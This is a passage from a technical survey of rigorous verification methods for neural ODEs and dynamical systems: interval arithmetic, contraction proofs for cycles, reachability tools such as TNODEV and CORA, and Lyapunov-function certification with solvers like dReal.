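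The proof covers only the x₂-axis, where x₁ is zero. Since a small x₁ shrinks at every step, the cycle also attracts states close enough to it on either side of the axis. The calculation does not determine how close they must be, and it does not cover Rychlik's starting point of (1, 1).

Rychlik's program covers the box in which both components lie between 0.78 and 1.22 with pieces at most 0.1 wide. It applies the solver map to each piece, cuts the results again, and discards any piece that has come near the cycle. The number of active pieces peaked at 9,752 after four steps and fell to zero after seven, though Rychlik reports that small changes to the settings could produce millions of pieces. The output is good evidence that the cycle captures the whole box, but it is not a proof, because the printed program takes two shortcuts that do not preserve the enclosure. It sets x₁ to exactly zero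 in pieces close to the axis, and it uses the midpoint of a piece's x₂ range to decide whether the piece has been captured.

### A test for equilibria and cycles

Mapping a set into itself works when a cycle attracts. Unstable equilibria and cycles also matter, because they often mark the edge of a region of attraction, and a simulation will hardly ever settle on one. A more general test, which covers both attracting and unstable cases, starts by writing the equilibrium or cycle as a zero of some function G. For an equilibrium of dx/dt = f(x), G is f.

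An ordinary program first finds an approximate zero x̄ and a matrix A that approximates the inverse of DG(x̄), the matrix of slopes of G at x̄. In the version that Cyranka and colleagues use, interval arithmetic then establishes three bounds:

‖A G(x̄)‖ ≤ Y
‖I − A DG(x̄)‖ ≤ Z₀
‖A [DG(x) − DG(x̄)]‖ ≤ Z₂ for every x within a distance r* of x̄

Here I is the identity matrix and double bars denote size. Y is small if x̄ is nearly a zero, Z₀ is small if A is close to the true inverse, and Z₂ is small if the slopes change little near x̄. If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*, then G has exactly one zero within r* of x̄, and it lies within Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) of x̄.

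*Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (Hénot and Takayasu, 2026) gives a short proof using the map T(x) = x − A G(x), which resembles one step of Newton's method for solving equations. The slopes of T are at most Z = Z₀ + Z₂, so T shrinks the distance between any two points near x̄ to at most Z times its original value. It moves x̄ itself by at most Y. A point within r of x̄ therefore lands within Y + Zr of x̄, which is at most r if r is at least Y/(1 − Z). T thus maps a ball around x̄ into itself and contracts it, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point in that ball. At that point A G(x) = 0. Since Z is less than 1, A is invertible, and so G(x) = 0.

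The false constant value of g, which repels computed states at a stiffness of 30, provides an example. It is a zero of G(x) = g(x) − x, and a rough calculation puts it near x̄ = 6.18. The slope of G there is about −2.5, so A = −0.4 will do. With r* = 0.01, outward rounding gives

Y = 0.00034, Z₀ = 0.00016, Z₂ = 0.0047

and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) is below 0.00035. The map therefore has exactly one fixed value within 0.01 of 6.18, and it lies within 0.00035 of 6.18. In this case algebra confirms the result, because the exact value is 5(√5 − 1), or 6.18034.

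For a cycle, the trick is to treat all its states as unknowns at once. A cycle of four states under g satisfies

x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁), x₃ = g(x₂), x₀ = g(x₃)

and moving everything to one side gives a function G with four inputs and four outputs. Each equation contains a single solver step, so the intervals do not widen through a long chain of steps. Alonso Mozo and colleagues add a check that the states in the proved cycle are all different, since a fixed value repeated four times satisfies the same equations. They use a slightly sharper form of the test, and their worked example needs only two digits of accuracy. For the logistic map 3.2x(1 − x), the rough guess of 0.51 and 0.79 was enough to prove a cycle of two states within about 0.016 of it. A better guess brought the error bound down to about 10⁻¹². They went on to prove more than 8,000 cycles for logistic maps and more than 800,000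 for a predator–prey model, most of them unstable.

Cyranka and colleagues proved the periodic orbits in their pendulum and cart controllers with the same stacked equations. When the proof failed at a fixed step size, they treated the step size as another unknown, which made success more likely. They believe their proof for a deep network controller was the first of its kind. Stacking does not help with long calculations for bad runs that do not repeat, because the program has to follow the run from start to finish. One such run of 1,000 steps needed numbers with 163 binary digits, against 53 in ordinary double precision, to keep the intervals narrow enough.

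Hénot and Takayasu applied the test to an equilibrium of a chaotic system with three state variables. They computed an approximation with Newton's method and proved that its error was below 10⁻¹⁶. This result concerns the flow because the test uses f directly.

A successful test proves that one zero exists near x̄, but someone assessing a learned model may need to know that it has no other equilibria in its operating range, which requires searching the whole region. Xu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which encloses f on a box and discards the box if the enclosure excludes zero. Otherwise, it either proves that the box contains exactly one zero, using a relative of the contraction test called the Krawczyk operator, or cuts the box in two. The search can stall where two equilibria merge, because the operator cannot confirm a repeated zero however small the box becomes. Most programs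 then report a very small box as undecided or accept it as a solution, so the number of boxes may differ from the number of equilibria. Xu and colleagues also found rare cases in which IbexSolve, a leading solver, appeared to miss solutions.

### From Moore to the Lorenz attractor

Moore introduced interval arithmetic in the 1960s to control rounding errors, and he identified the wrapping effect. The first landmark proof to use it came in 1982, when Oscar Lanford proved a conjecture about period doubling. Mitchell Feigenbaum had observed that the doublings follow the same numerical pattern, with the same constants, in very different maps. The solver map g goes through such a sequence of doublings as stiffness rises. Lanford turned the conjecture into a fixed-point problem whose unknown is a whole function, used interval arithmetic to bound the function's Taylor coefficients, and finished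 with a contraction argument like the one above.

In the late 1980s, Lohner's method made it practical to enclose the solutions of differential equations over long times. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025), an earlier paper by Zhang and Yap, reports that experts still regard it as the best technique against wrapping, although nobody has worked out its computational complexity. In 1999 Warwick Tucker used interval arithmetic to prove that the Lorenz attractor exists. This butterfly-shaped chaotic set comes from a simplified model of convection. People had plotted it by computer for decades, but nobody had proved that the equations have such an attractor. Tucker's proof settled the fourteenth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open questions, and the survey *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018) calls it the most celebrated result of interval methods in analysis.

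More recently, *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes computer-assisted proofs that solutions of certain fluid equations, including a version of Euler's equations for a fluid with a boundary, become infinite in finite time. The proofs start from a numerical approximation to the shape of the solution as it blows up. *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler with $C^{1, 1/3-}$ Velocity I* (2026), another proof of this kind, includes some code that is kept separate from the rigorous part and that readers don't need to run to verify the theorem. The same separation makes certificates possible for neural networks. Training can produce a candidate by any method, however unreliable, because the proof depends only on the check that follows.

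## Bounding every trajectory of a neural ODE over a fixed time

The contraction test locates a single equilibrium or cycle, but many safety claims concern a set of starting states over a limited period. An example is a ten-second version of the earlier claim that a pendulum released within 30 degrees stays within 40. Reachability analysis proves such claims by enclosing every trajectory at once.

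### From a starting set to a verdict

The reachable set at a given time contains all the states that trajectories from the starting set can occupy at that time. The reachable tube is the union of these sets over the whole period. Proving the pendulum claim requires the tube, because a pendulum that passes 40 degrees after one second may be back at 10 degrees after ten.

A verification program works through four steps:

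1. It takes a starting set and a safe set, such as angles up to 30 degrees and angles up to 40.
2. It computes an enclosure of the reachable set or tube.
3. It compares the enclosure with the safe set. If the enclosure lies inside, the claim holds for every starting state.
4. If part of the enclosure lies outside, it cuts the starting set in two and repeats the calculation for each half.

An enclosure that extends past the safe set is inconclusive, because it may be too loose. Smaller starting sets give tighter enclosures, so splitting the starting set can give a conclusive result. The program stops when it has proved every piece safe or used up its budget.

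### Enclosing one time step

The second step is the difficult one, because the enclosure has to contain the exact flow. Validated integration builds this enclosure one time step at a time. The equation dx/dt = x² is simple enough to work through by hand, with starting states X = [1, 1.25] and a step of h = 0.125.

The program first looks for an a priori enclosure, a rough box B that holds every trajectory for the whole step. It guesses B and checks that

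X + [0, h] f(B) lies inside B

For the guess B = [0.9, 1.6], f(B) is [0.81, 2.56] and the left-hand side is [1, 1.57]. As long as a trajectory stays in B, its rate of change lies in f(B), so the trajectory remains between 1 and 1.57. It therefore never reaches the edge of B and cannot leave during the step.

The program then takes a Taylor step, which here means an Euler step plus a bound on its error:

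x(h) lies in x + h f(x) + (h²/2) f′(B) f(B)

The last term is the remainder, which for this equation equals h²B³, or [0.011, 0.064]. The Euler part maps X to [1.125, 1.446], so the enclosure after one step is [1.136, 1.510]. The exact reachable set is about [1.143, 1.481]. The enclosure becomes the starting set for the next step. Practical tools use more Taylor terms to make the remainder smaller.

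The check on B also limits the step size. The trajectory that starts at 1.25 goes to infinity at time 0.8, but no B passes the check if h is greater than 0.2. A program that finds no suitable B has to shorten the step.

In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) work through the same equation, starting set and step with a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an error interval. They guess that the solution from a starting state z stays within 1/8 of z + z²t. Substituting the guess into the equation and integrating gives a curve at most 0.047 below and 0.083 above the polynomial. That range lies inside the guessed one, so a fixed-point theorem proves that the guess contains the true solution. The polynomial keeps z as a variable, so the program can still track how each final state depends on its starting state. This reduces both the dependency problem and wrapping.

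### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

When the state has several components, the tightness of the enclosure also depends on the shape of the sets used to build it. A box, which has one range for each variable, takes little memory to store and little computation to compare, but it cannot rotate with the set of states it encloses.

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ called generators. It contains all the points

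c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ

with every α between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. Turning or stretching a zonotope produces another zonotope, so linear motion causes no overestimation. The rotating square that grew so fast in boxes would remain a square.

A star set uses the same formula, but its coefficients must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The inequalities can cut off corners, so a star set can represent any bounded convex shape with flat faces. Star sets are useful for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero, because the inequalities can record known constraints on each unit's output. However, finding the exact range of one variable requires solving linear optimisation problems.

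Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, combined these shapes in a tool, NNVODE. It handles models in which a neural ODE sits between ordinary network layers. It uses star sets for the ordinary layers and passes the neural ODE to CORA, a general reachability library based on zonotopes. NNVODE later became part of NNV 2.0, a broader verification tool for neural networks. NNV 2.0 runs one reachability calculation per query, without splitting the starting set.

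### Mixed monotonicity

Some systems preserve order, meaning that a trajectory that starts below another in every variable stays below it. For such a system, the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a starting box bound all the others. The pendulum does not preserve order, because a larger angle pulls the speed down. Continuous-time mixed monotonicity handles this case by tracking the lower corner x and the upper corner x̂ together in a system with twice as many variables.

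The method has three steps. The program first bounds the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how strongly each variable affects the rate of change of every other, over the whole reachable tube. It then builds a decomposition function D(x, x̂) with D(x, x) = f(x). Raising any other variable in the first argument must never lower a component of D, and raising any variable in the second must never increase one. Finally, it integrates

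dx/dt = D(x, x̂)
dx̂/dt = D(x̂, x)

from the two corners of the starting box. At every later time, x and x̂ are the corners of a box that contains the reachable set.

The signs of the Jacobian entries determine which argument of D supplies each variable. If increasing xⱼ always raises the rate of change of another variable, D takes xⱼ from the first argument, and if it always lowers that rate, D takes it from the second. If the slope of that rate with respect to xⱼ can lie anywhere between −a and b, D can take xⱼ from the first argument and add a(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ). This term makes the total slope in xⱼ at least zero and vanishes when x and x̂ are equal.

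For a pendulum within 90 degrees of its hanging position, a higher speed always raises the rate of change of the angle, and a larger angle always lowers that of the speed. The doubled system is therefore

dθ_low/dt = ω_low
dω_low/dt = −(g/L) sin θ_high − c ω_low
dθ_high/dt = ω_high
dω_high/dt = −(g/L) sin θ_low − c ω_high

One run of these four equations bounds every swing that starts in the box. But the second equation combines the lowest speed with the highest angle, even if no single pendulum has both, and the error builds up. If the one-metre pendulum with light friction from the first section is released from small angles that span one degree, then after one second the true range has narrowed by about 5 per cent, while the computed range has grown to about 11 degrees.

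*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) tests two ways of tightening the boxes on a two-variable model whose trajectories form a spiral and a five-variable model called the fixed-point attractor. Dividing the period into shorter steps did not tighten the boxes for either model, and on the spiral it increased the computing time from 0.66 to 63 seconds.

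The other way was to enclose only trajectories that start on the boundary of the box. This is enough because the flow is continuous and reversible, so it carries the boundary of the starting set to the boundary of the reachable set. A box with n variables has 2n faces, so the work grows only in proportion to n. This method cut the reported looseness by about half on the spiral but did not change it on the fixed-point attractor.

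### Splitting with TNODEV

TNODEV combines mixed monotonicity with the splitting loop. Its default calculation is loose but fast enough to repeat on many pieces. Sayed and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which variable to split. The width rule picks the variable with the widest range. The sensitivity rule multiplies each width by the largest slope the Jacobian bounds allow. The trial rule shifts the piece slightly along each variable and repeats the reachability calculation to see how the enclosure changes.

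They ran each rule on six models. In the cart-and-pole model, a neural controller balances a pole on a moving cart. In the cruise-control models, a car must keep its distance from another that brakes suddenly. A neural ODE describes part of the vehicles' motion. The table gives the time each proof took, with the number of pieces in brackets.

| Model | Variables | Width rule | Sensitivity rule | Trial rule |
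|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 6.8 s (16) | 6.5 s (15) | unknown |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 15.6 s (3) | 10.8 s (2) | 47.0 s (6) |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 53.8 s (9) | 34.5 s (5) | 53.8 s (2) |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 4.8 min (8) | 2.7 min (4) | unknown |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | 8 | 20.0 min (21) | 29.6 min (19) | unknown |
| Cart and pole | 12 | 2.7 min (1,019) | 56 s (32) | unknown |

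TNODEV proved safety in 14 of the 18 runs. All four failures came from the trial rule, which needs an extra reachability calculation for every variable each time it cuts a piece. TNODEV proved all six claims with each of the other two rules.

The claims are modest. In the cart-and-pole test, each of the 12 variables started within 0.0001 of its central value. TNODEV's formal definition of safety also covers only the state at the final time, so a proof in that form does not rule out an earlier violation.

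Sayed and colleagues also compared a single TNODEV calculation, without splitting, with NNV 2.0 and CORA. On the nonlinear spiral, TNODEV took 0.30 seconds, 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 83 times faster than CORA, but its enclosure was about four times as wide as theirs. The spiral rotates the starting box, which is the worst case for an enclosure made of boxes. On the fixed-point attractor, TNODEV was still much faster, and its enclosure was only 1.4 times as wide as CORA's. It was also narrower than NNV 2.0's, although the comparison measured the box around NNV 2.0's star set, which can be looser than the set itself.

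TNODEV's speed advantage over CORA is puzzling because TNODEV calls CORA to compute the reachable tube for the Jacobian bounds. The paper's breakdown of the computation needed for one calculation includes the Jacobian bounds, the construction of D and the integration, but not the tube. Either the reported times exclude the tube computation, or TNODEV computes the tube with much coarser settings.

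The limits of boxes were clearest on two classifiers of handwritten digits, each with a linear differential equation between its ordinary layers. An image was certified if its label provably stayed the same when every pixel could change by up to half a grey level out of 255. TNODEV certified 29 of 50 images on the smaller network and 30 of 50 on the larger, while NNV 2.0 certified 49 and 50. When Sayed and colleagues doubled the permitted change, TNODEV certified one image on each network, while the published results for NNV 2.0 were again 49 and 50. TNODEV's faster mode took 0.83 seconds per image on the larger network, compared with 166 seconds for NNV 2.0.

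For the linear equation, TNODEV used a formula for the exact solution, x(t) = Mx(0) + c, where M is a matrix exponential, and computed the smallest box containing the solutions. Its results are therefore not evidence for mixed monotonicity, which certified no images when all the pixels could change. NNV 2.0 handled the ordinary layers for both tools, so the only important difference was the shape of the set passed through the linear equation. A star set is exact there, while the box widened the ranges by a factor of seven to eight in total.

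### An ordinary solver inside a sound method

Sayed and colleagues describe TNODEV as a sound verifier. The theorem behind mixed monotonicity supports this claim if the doubled system is solved exactly. But TNODEV uses an ordinary numerical solver, and the paper gives no bound on the solver's error, so the computed box may be too small.

The equation dx/dt = x shows how this could lead to a false proof. It has only one variable, so the method follows the two ends of the starting interval. If the interval is [1, 1.1], the exact upper end after one second is 2.99. Euler's method with steps of 0.1 gives 2.85, so the program would report a proof of the false claim that x is below 2.9 after one second.

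A good adaptive solver would make a far smaller error, and the boxes are usually loose enough to absorb it, so the published verdicts are probably right. But the theorem's soundness does not yet extend to the whole TNODEV program, which is sound only when the solver's error is smaller than the slack in the enclosure. The splitting loop makes this harder to assume, because it tightens the enclosures and stops as soon as they fit inside the safe set.

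The gap can probably be closed. The doubled system starts from a single point, so validated integration should be able to enclose its solution without much overestimation. The program would then use the outer ends of that enclosure as the corners of the box.

The two earlier statistical tools, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability and GoTube, enclose the trajectories in balls, and GoTube extended the approach to longer periods. Their bounds can also be wrong, but they come with a stated probability of error that a user can include in a risk calculation. TNODEV's solver error is probably a smaller risk, but nobody has quantified it. Deterministic tools for neural ODEs began with NNVODE in 2022, and TNODEV has since proved a claim about the cart-and-pole model introduced in the statistical work.

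### Proofs about the computed steps

GAINS, which Zeqiri and colleagues introduced in 2023, bounds the numerical solver's output directly, so it does not need to account for solver error. It restricts an adaptive solver to a fixed set of step sizes, which leaves finitely many possible sequences of steps, and bounds the output over all of them. This suits a classifier, because its label comes from the solver's output. For a model of a physical system, the bounds hold for the simulation but may not hold for the exact solution of the equation.

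Each block of a residual network maps its input u to u + f(u), which is exactly one Euler step of length one. The margin described earlier between such a step and the exact flow can therefore be used to extend a safety proof from a neural ODE to the matching residual network, or from the network to the ODE.

Sayed and colleagues tested the transfer on the fixed-point attractor. Their margin was at most 0.064 in any variable. An earlier formula gave a margin of 0.64 in every variable, which made the region about 16 million times larger in volume. They could prove safety in both directions with the smaller margin, but in neither direction with the larger one. A margin was necessary because some of the neural ODE's sampled outputs fell outside the set computed for the residual network.

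The transfer still requires reachability analysis of the neural ODE, because the margin depends on the ODE's reachable tube over the whole step. It may help when that tube is too loose to prove the claim directly but tight enough to give a small margin.

### General reachability tools in 2026

General tools for nonlinear equations have a longer track record, and both NNV 2.0 and TNODEV depend on one of them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 friendly competition between six such tools on seven problems. None of the problems was a neural ODE, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the tools work on learned models.

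One problem is a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, followed for 20 time units. The competition varied the size of the starting box. Each entry in the table gives the computing time and the width of the final range of one variable.

| Tool | Start within ±0.01 | Start within ±0.05 | Start within ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s, 0.004 | 99 s, 0.029 | 299 s, 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 s, 0.004 | 17 s, 0.042 | 248 s, 0.060 |
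| DynIbex | 12 s, 0.01 | 29 s, 0.40 | 1,820 s, 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s, 0.003 | 0.7 s, 0.019 | 0.9 s, 0.031 |

For three of the four tools, a starting box ten times as wide took more than ten times as long. DynIbex also had to cut the largest box into 64 pieces. JuliaReach was by far the fastest, but when Qian and Platzer ran an independent proof checker on this model at all three box sizes, it rejected JuliaReach's calculations and confirmed Ariadne's. A rejection means that the exported calculation fails to prove the enclosure, which may still be correct.

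The tools also need much manual adjustment. On a pair of coupled oscillators, the CORA team split the starting set into 13 pieces and inserted two artificial surfaces across the flow to shrink the enclosure, which would otherwise have grown uncontrollably. Ariadne could not finish that problem in a reasonable time. An engineer with a new neural ODE should expect similar work, and a proof may fail because of the tool's settings even when the model meets the requirement.

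### Beyond the final time

A proof that covers ten seconds doesn't cover what happens afterwards, and no general procedure can remove the time limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers neural ODEs with five variables, built from linear pieces and simulated in discrete steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a trajectory will ever enter a given region. Limiting the steps makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a proof for a particular model.

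A finite calculation covers all later times if the reachable set returns inside the starting set and the law of motion does not change with time. If every trajectory is back in the starting set after T seconds, the same enclosure applies to the next T seconds and to every period after that, so the tube over the first T seconds contains all later states. The same reasoning applied to the interval J, which the false cycle's solver map carried back into itself after four steps.

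One of the competition problems requires such a return. A model of an electricity grid with 14 connection points has a fault that lasts 0.03 seconds, and the tool has to show that the reachable set is back inside the starting set within five seconds. Only CORA showed this, and it took 299 seconds to compute. The argument for all later times then applies to a grid that has the same fault again on the same schedule. A grid with no further faults needs a separate calculation.

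Over one full swing of the lightly damped pendulum, which takes about two seconds, every small deviation from rest shrinks by about 10 per cent. If an enclosure overestimates the reachable set by less than this margin, it fits back inside the starting set, which proves that small swings stay small forever. Mixed monotonicity could prove this only by splitting the starting set very finely, because its range of angles grows to 11 times its original width after just one second.

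## Proving stability and invariance

Reachability analysis must follow trajectories, and its enclosures tend to widen over time. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove claims about all future time without following any trajectory. His method needs only the rate of change at each state, which a program can bound over one box of states at a time.

### Lyapunov's conditions

Suppose that x = 0 is an equilibrium of dx/dt = f(x) and that D is a region around it. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state in D so that

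V(0) = 0
V(x) > 0 for every other x in D
dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x in D

Here ∇V is the vector of slopes of V. By the chain rule, ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x, so a program can compute this rate without solving the equation. If all three conditions hold, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

The model for the idea is energy. Apart from a constant factor, the pendulum from the first section has the energy

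E = ω²/2 + (g/L)(1 − cos θ)

and its law of motion gives dE/dt = −cω². Friction drains energy whenever the pendulum moves. At the top of each swing ω is momentarily zero, so E just misses the third condition. A further argument, LaSalle's invariance principle, closes this gap: the pendulum cannot remain at a state with ω = 0 unless that state is an equilibrium.

The three conditions do not show that every trajectory starting in D converges, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still falling. For example, the pendulum's energy decreases at every angle, but a fast enough pendulum still goes over the top. To rule this out, engineers use a sublevel set, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) gives the textbook result that if a closed and bounded sublevel set lies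 wholly inside the region where V decreases, it is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, meaning that every trajectory starting in it converges.

A trajectory that starts with V ≤ c cannot leave the sublevel set, because V would have to rise above c, and V only falls. To prove convergence, suppose V levelled off at a positive value v instead of falling to zero. The trajectory would then stay in the set of states where v ≤ V ≤ c. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so dV/dt has a negative maximum −m on it. V would fall by at least m per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. V therefore falls to zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium.

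The sublevel set can be much smaller than the region a program has checked. If D is a box with equal sides and V is the squared distance from its centre, the largest sublevel set inside D is the ball that just fits. With two state variables, the ball fills 79 per cent of the box. This falls to 52 per cent with three, 8 per cent with six and 0.03 per cent with twelve. A neural network can represent functions whose sublevel sets fit the box, or the true region of attraction, far better than a ball does.

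### A neural ODE with one neuron

The following neural ODE has a single tanh neuron and a linear term:

dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x)

The right-hand side is zero at 0 and at about ±1.915. Between 0 and 1.915 it is negative, so x falls towards 0, and beyond 1.915 it is positive, so x grows without limit. The region of attraction of 0 is therefore about (−1.915, 1.915). A graph is enough to find this region here, but not for a model with several state variables and hundreds of neurons, so the proof below uses only steps that a program can repeat on a larger network.

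Let V = x²/2, so dV/dt = x(x − 2 tanh x). The first two conditions clearly hold. For the third, interval evaluation with outward rounding gives the following enclosures.

| Box for x | x − 2 tanh x | dV/dt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.5] | [−0.811, −0.023] | [−1.217, −0.023] | decreases |
| [0.75, 1] | [−0.774, −0.270] | [−0.774, −0.202] | decreases |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [−0.771, −0.174] | [−0.579, −0.087] | decreases |
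| [0, 0.5] | [−0.925, 0.500] | [−0.463, 0.250] | undecided |

The result of the check depends on the choice of boxes. On the wider box [0.5, 1], the upper end of x − 2 tanh x would be 1 − 0.924 = 0.076, and the check would fail.

The last box, [0, 0.5], needs a different argument. The derivative of x − 2 tanh x is 2 tanh²(x) − 1, which interval evaluation places in [−1, −0.572] on this box. Since the rate of change is zero at x = 0 and its slope is at most −0.572, it is at most −0.572x throughout the box. This gives dV/dt ≤ −0.572x², which is negative everywhere in the box except at the equilibrium.

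Replacing x with −x changes the sign of x − 2 tanh x but leaves dV/dt unchanged, so the proof also covers negative states. V therefore decreases everywhere on [−1.5, 1.5] except at 0. This interval is the sublevel set V ≤ 1.125, so every trajectory that starts in it converges to 0.

The certified interval covers 78 per cent of the true region, and the certificate gives no information about states outside it. Three more boxes, [1.5, 1.8], [1.8, 1.89] and [1.89, 1.91], would extend the proof to 1.91. The boxes have to shrink towards 1.915 because the rate of change approaches zero there, and no finite number of them reaches that point.

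### The difficulty next to the equilibrium

Splitting [0, 0.5] into smaller boxes would not have made direct evaluation work. For any box [0, b], the computed upper bound on x − 2 tanh x is b − 2 tanh(0) = b, which is positive however small b is. A box [a, b] with a > 0 passes only if b is less than 2 tanh(a), which is less than 2a. The upper end of each box must therefore be less than twice its lower end, so a program that works towards zero produces an endless series of ever smaller boxes.

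Other Lyapunov functions have the same problem, because dV/dt is zero at the equilibrium. Any enclosure of dV/dt over a box that contains the equilibrium must contain zero, so it cannot prove that dV/dt is strictly negative elsewhere in the box. The derivative argument avoids this by factoring out the zero. It is the mean value form from the section on interval arithmetic, centred on the equilibrium.

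With several state variables, the counterpart is a linearised argument. Let A be the matrix of slopes of f at the equilibrium. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, there are symmetric matrices P and Q with positive eigenvalues such that

AᵀP + PA = −Q

The function xᵀPx then serves as a local Lyapunov function. Along trajectories it changes at a rate of at most −(λ − K|x|)|x|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q and K is a bound that depends on how strongly f curves. This rate is negative whenever 0 < |x| < λ/K. A complete proof joins this small ball around the equilibrium to the region the boxes cover.

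### Automatic search for a Lyapunov function

For the single neuron, x²/2 worked at the first attempt. No general method finds a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system, so recent work trains a neural network to be one. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe a typical loop, in which they train a controller and a Lyapunov function together:

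1. Training starts from sampled states and penalises each one where V is too small or does not fall fast enough. Subtracting the network's output at the equilibrium makes V(0) exactly zero.
2. A fast search looks for states that break the conditions, for example by moving samples step by step in the direction that increases the penalty. The program adds these counterexamples to the training data and trains again.
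3. When the fast search finds no more, a solver checks the whole region outside a small ball around the equilibrium. If it finds a violation, the loop returns to training.
4. A linearised argument covers the ball.

Hu and colleagues place 30 per cent of the fast search's starting points on the surface of the excluded ball, because the solver is most likely to fail there.

The third step uses dReal, a solver by Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke that handles functions such as sine and tanh. dReal searches for a violation of the desired claim, such as a state outside the ball where dV/dt ≥ 0. It computes bounds on the expressions over a box of states, discards the box if the bounds rule out a violation, and otherwise splits it into smaller boxes. If it discards every box, the claim is proved.

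dReal's other possible answer, that the condition is violated, is weaker because dReal works with a tolerance δ and may report a violation when the condition holds by less than δ. For the single neuron, dV/dt is close to −x² near zero, so with δ = 0.0001 dReal could raise a false alarm at any state within about 0.01 of the equilibrium. This is a second reason for excluding a ball around the equilibrium. Even a genuine counterexample disproves only the candidate function, and the system may still be stable.

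The main alternative, branch and bound, also cuts the region into pieces, but it usually bounds the network on each piece between linear functions, which follow the network more closely than plain intervals. The most widely used program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using it for control, also leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Without a linearised argument for that neighbourhood, such a check proves only that trajectories reach the smallest sublevel set containing it and then stay there, which may be enough for an engineer but is not asymptotic stability.

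*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) criticises interval methods because their bounds are often too wide to be useful on large regions, and solvers such as dReal because they scale poorly. It proposes training networks with limited slopes, for which formulas bound the curvature in advance. A Taylor expansion then gives tighter bounds on each piece.

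### Results from 2025 and 2026

Published proofs of this kind mostly concern two or three state variables. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use a candidate that is positive by design, the square of a network's output plus a quadratic term xᵀPx. They choose P so that V provably decreases near the equilibrium. One of their examples is the Van der Pol oscillator in reverse time, a standard test whose region of attraction has a curved, lopsided edge:

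dx₁/dt = −x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂

They divide the region into small squares around a 50-by-50 grid of points and run dReal on the squares in parallel. When a square fails, they remove it along with all grid points where V is higher, so the remaining set still approximates a sublevel set. All the failures they saw were at the edge of the estimate. The final estimate was larger than those from quadratic functions and close to the true region.

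| Work | System | State variables | Region checked | Radius excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | Van der Pol, reversed | 2 | ±3 in each | 0.0001 |
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | Polynomial system with four equilibria | 2 | ±1.5 in each | 0.0001 |
| Hu and colleagues | Lorenz system with a neural controller | 3 | ±1 in each | 0.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Magnetically levitated ball with a neural controller | 3 | ±1.5 mm in the air gap | 0.04 (scaled) |

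Bechihi and Kapnopoulos report no computing times and no areas for their certified regions. The regions in the two controlled examples are small compared with how far the systems can move. The uncontrolled Lorenz system has two other equilibria at about (±8.5, ±8.5, 27), far outside the verified box, and its chaotic motion extends even further. The ball hovers at a gap of 7 millimetres, and the proof covers deviations of about a fifth of that distance.

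The linearised step in these two examples is also not a proof. Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature of the law as the largest value at densely sampled states, which can miss the true maximum. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, although a trajectory in the local argument can pass slightly outside it. For the Lorenz system this hardly matters, because the excluded radius of 0.1 is far below the limit of 0.83 that their estimate allows. For the levitated ball the radius is 0.04 and the limit is 0.062, so the argument fails if the true curvature is more than about 1.5 times the sampled one. Interval evaluation of the second derivatives over a slightly larger ball would fix both problems.

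Using a simpler kind of network for V may scale better. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) build V from ReLU units, so it consists of flat pieces, each on a region with straight edges. A flat piece has its minimum at a corner, so the program can prove that V is positive by checking the corners. ∇V is constant within each region, so the program only has to bound the law of motion there, and it can treat the regions in parallel.

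The method is illustrated with the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, which is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. An early candidate Lyapunov function with eight neurons divided the box from −10 to 10 in each variable into 16 regions. The check found violations in ten of them, which were then used for further training.

Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program lists the regions of a ReLU network over 150 times faster than competing tools. They say this speed helps them prove the stability of systems that the best existing verifiers cannot handle. An earlier paper on the same program, *Hyperlyve: Hyperplane Partitioning for Neural Lyapunov Verification* (2026), describes a case in which α,β-CROWN examined 136 million pieces of one part of the problem without settling it. Such cases are unlikely to disappear, because Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking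 a candidate is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

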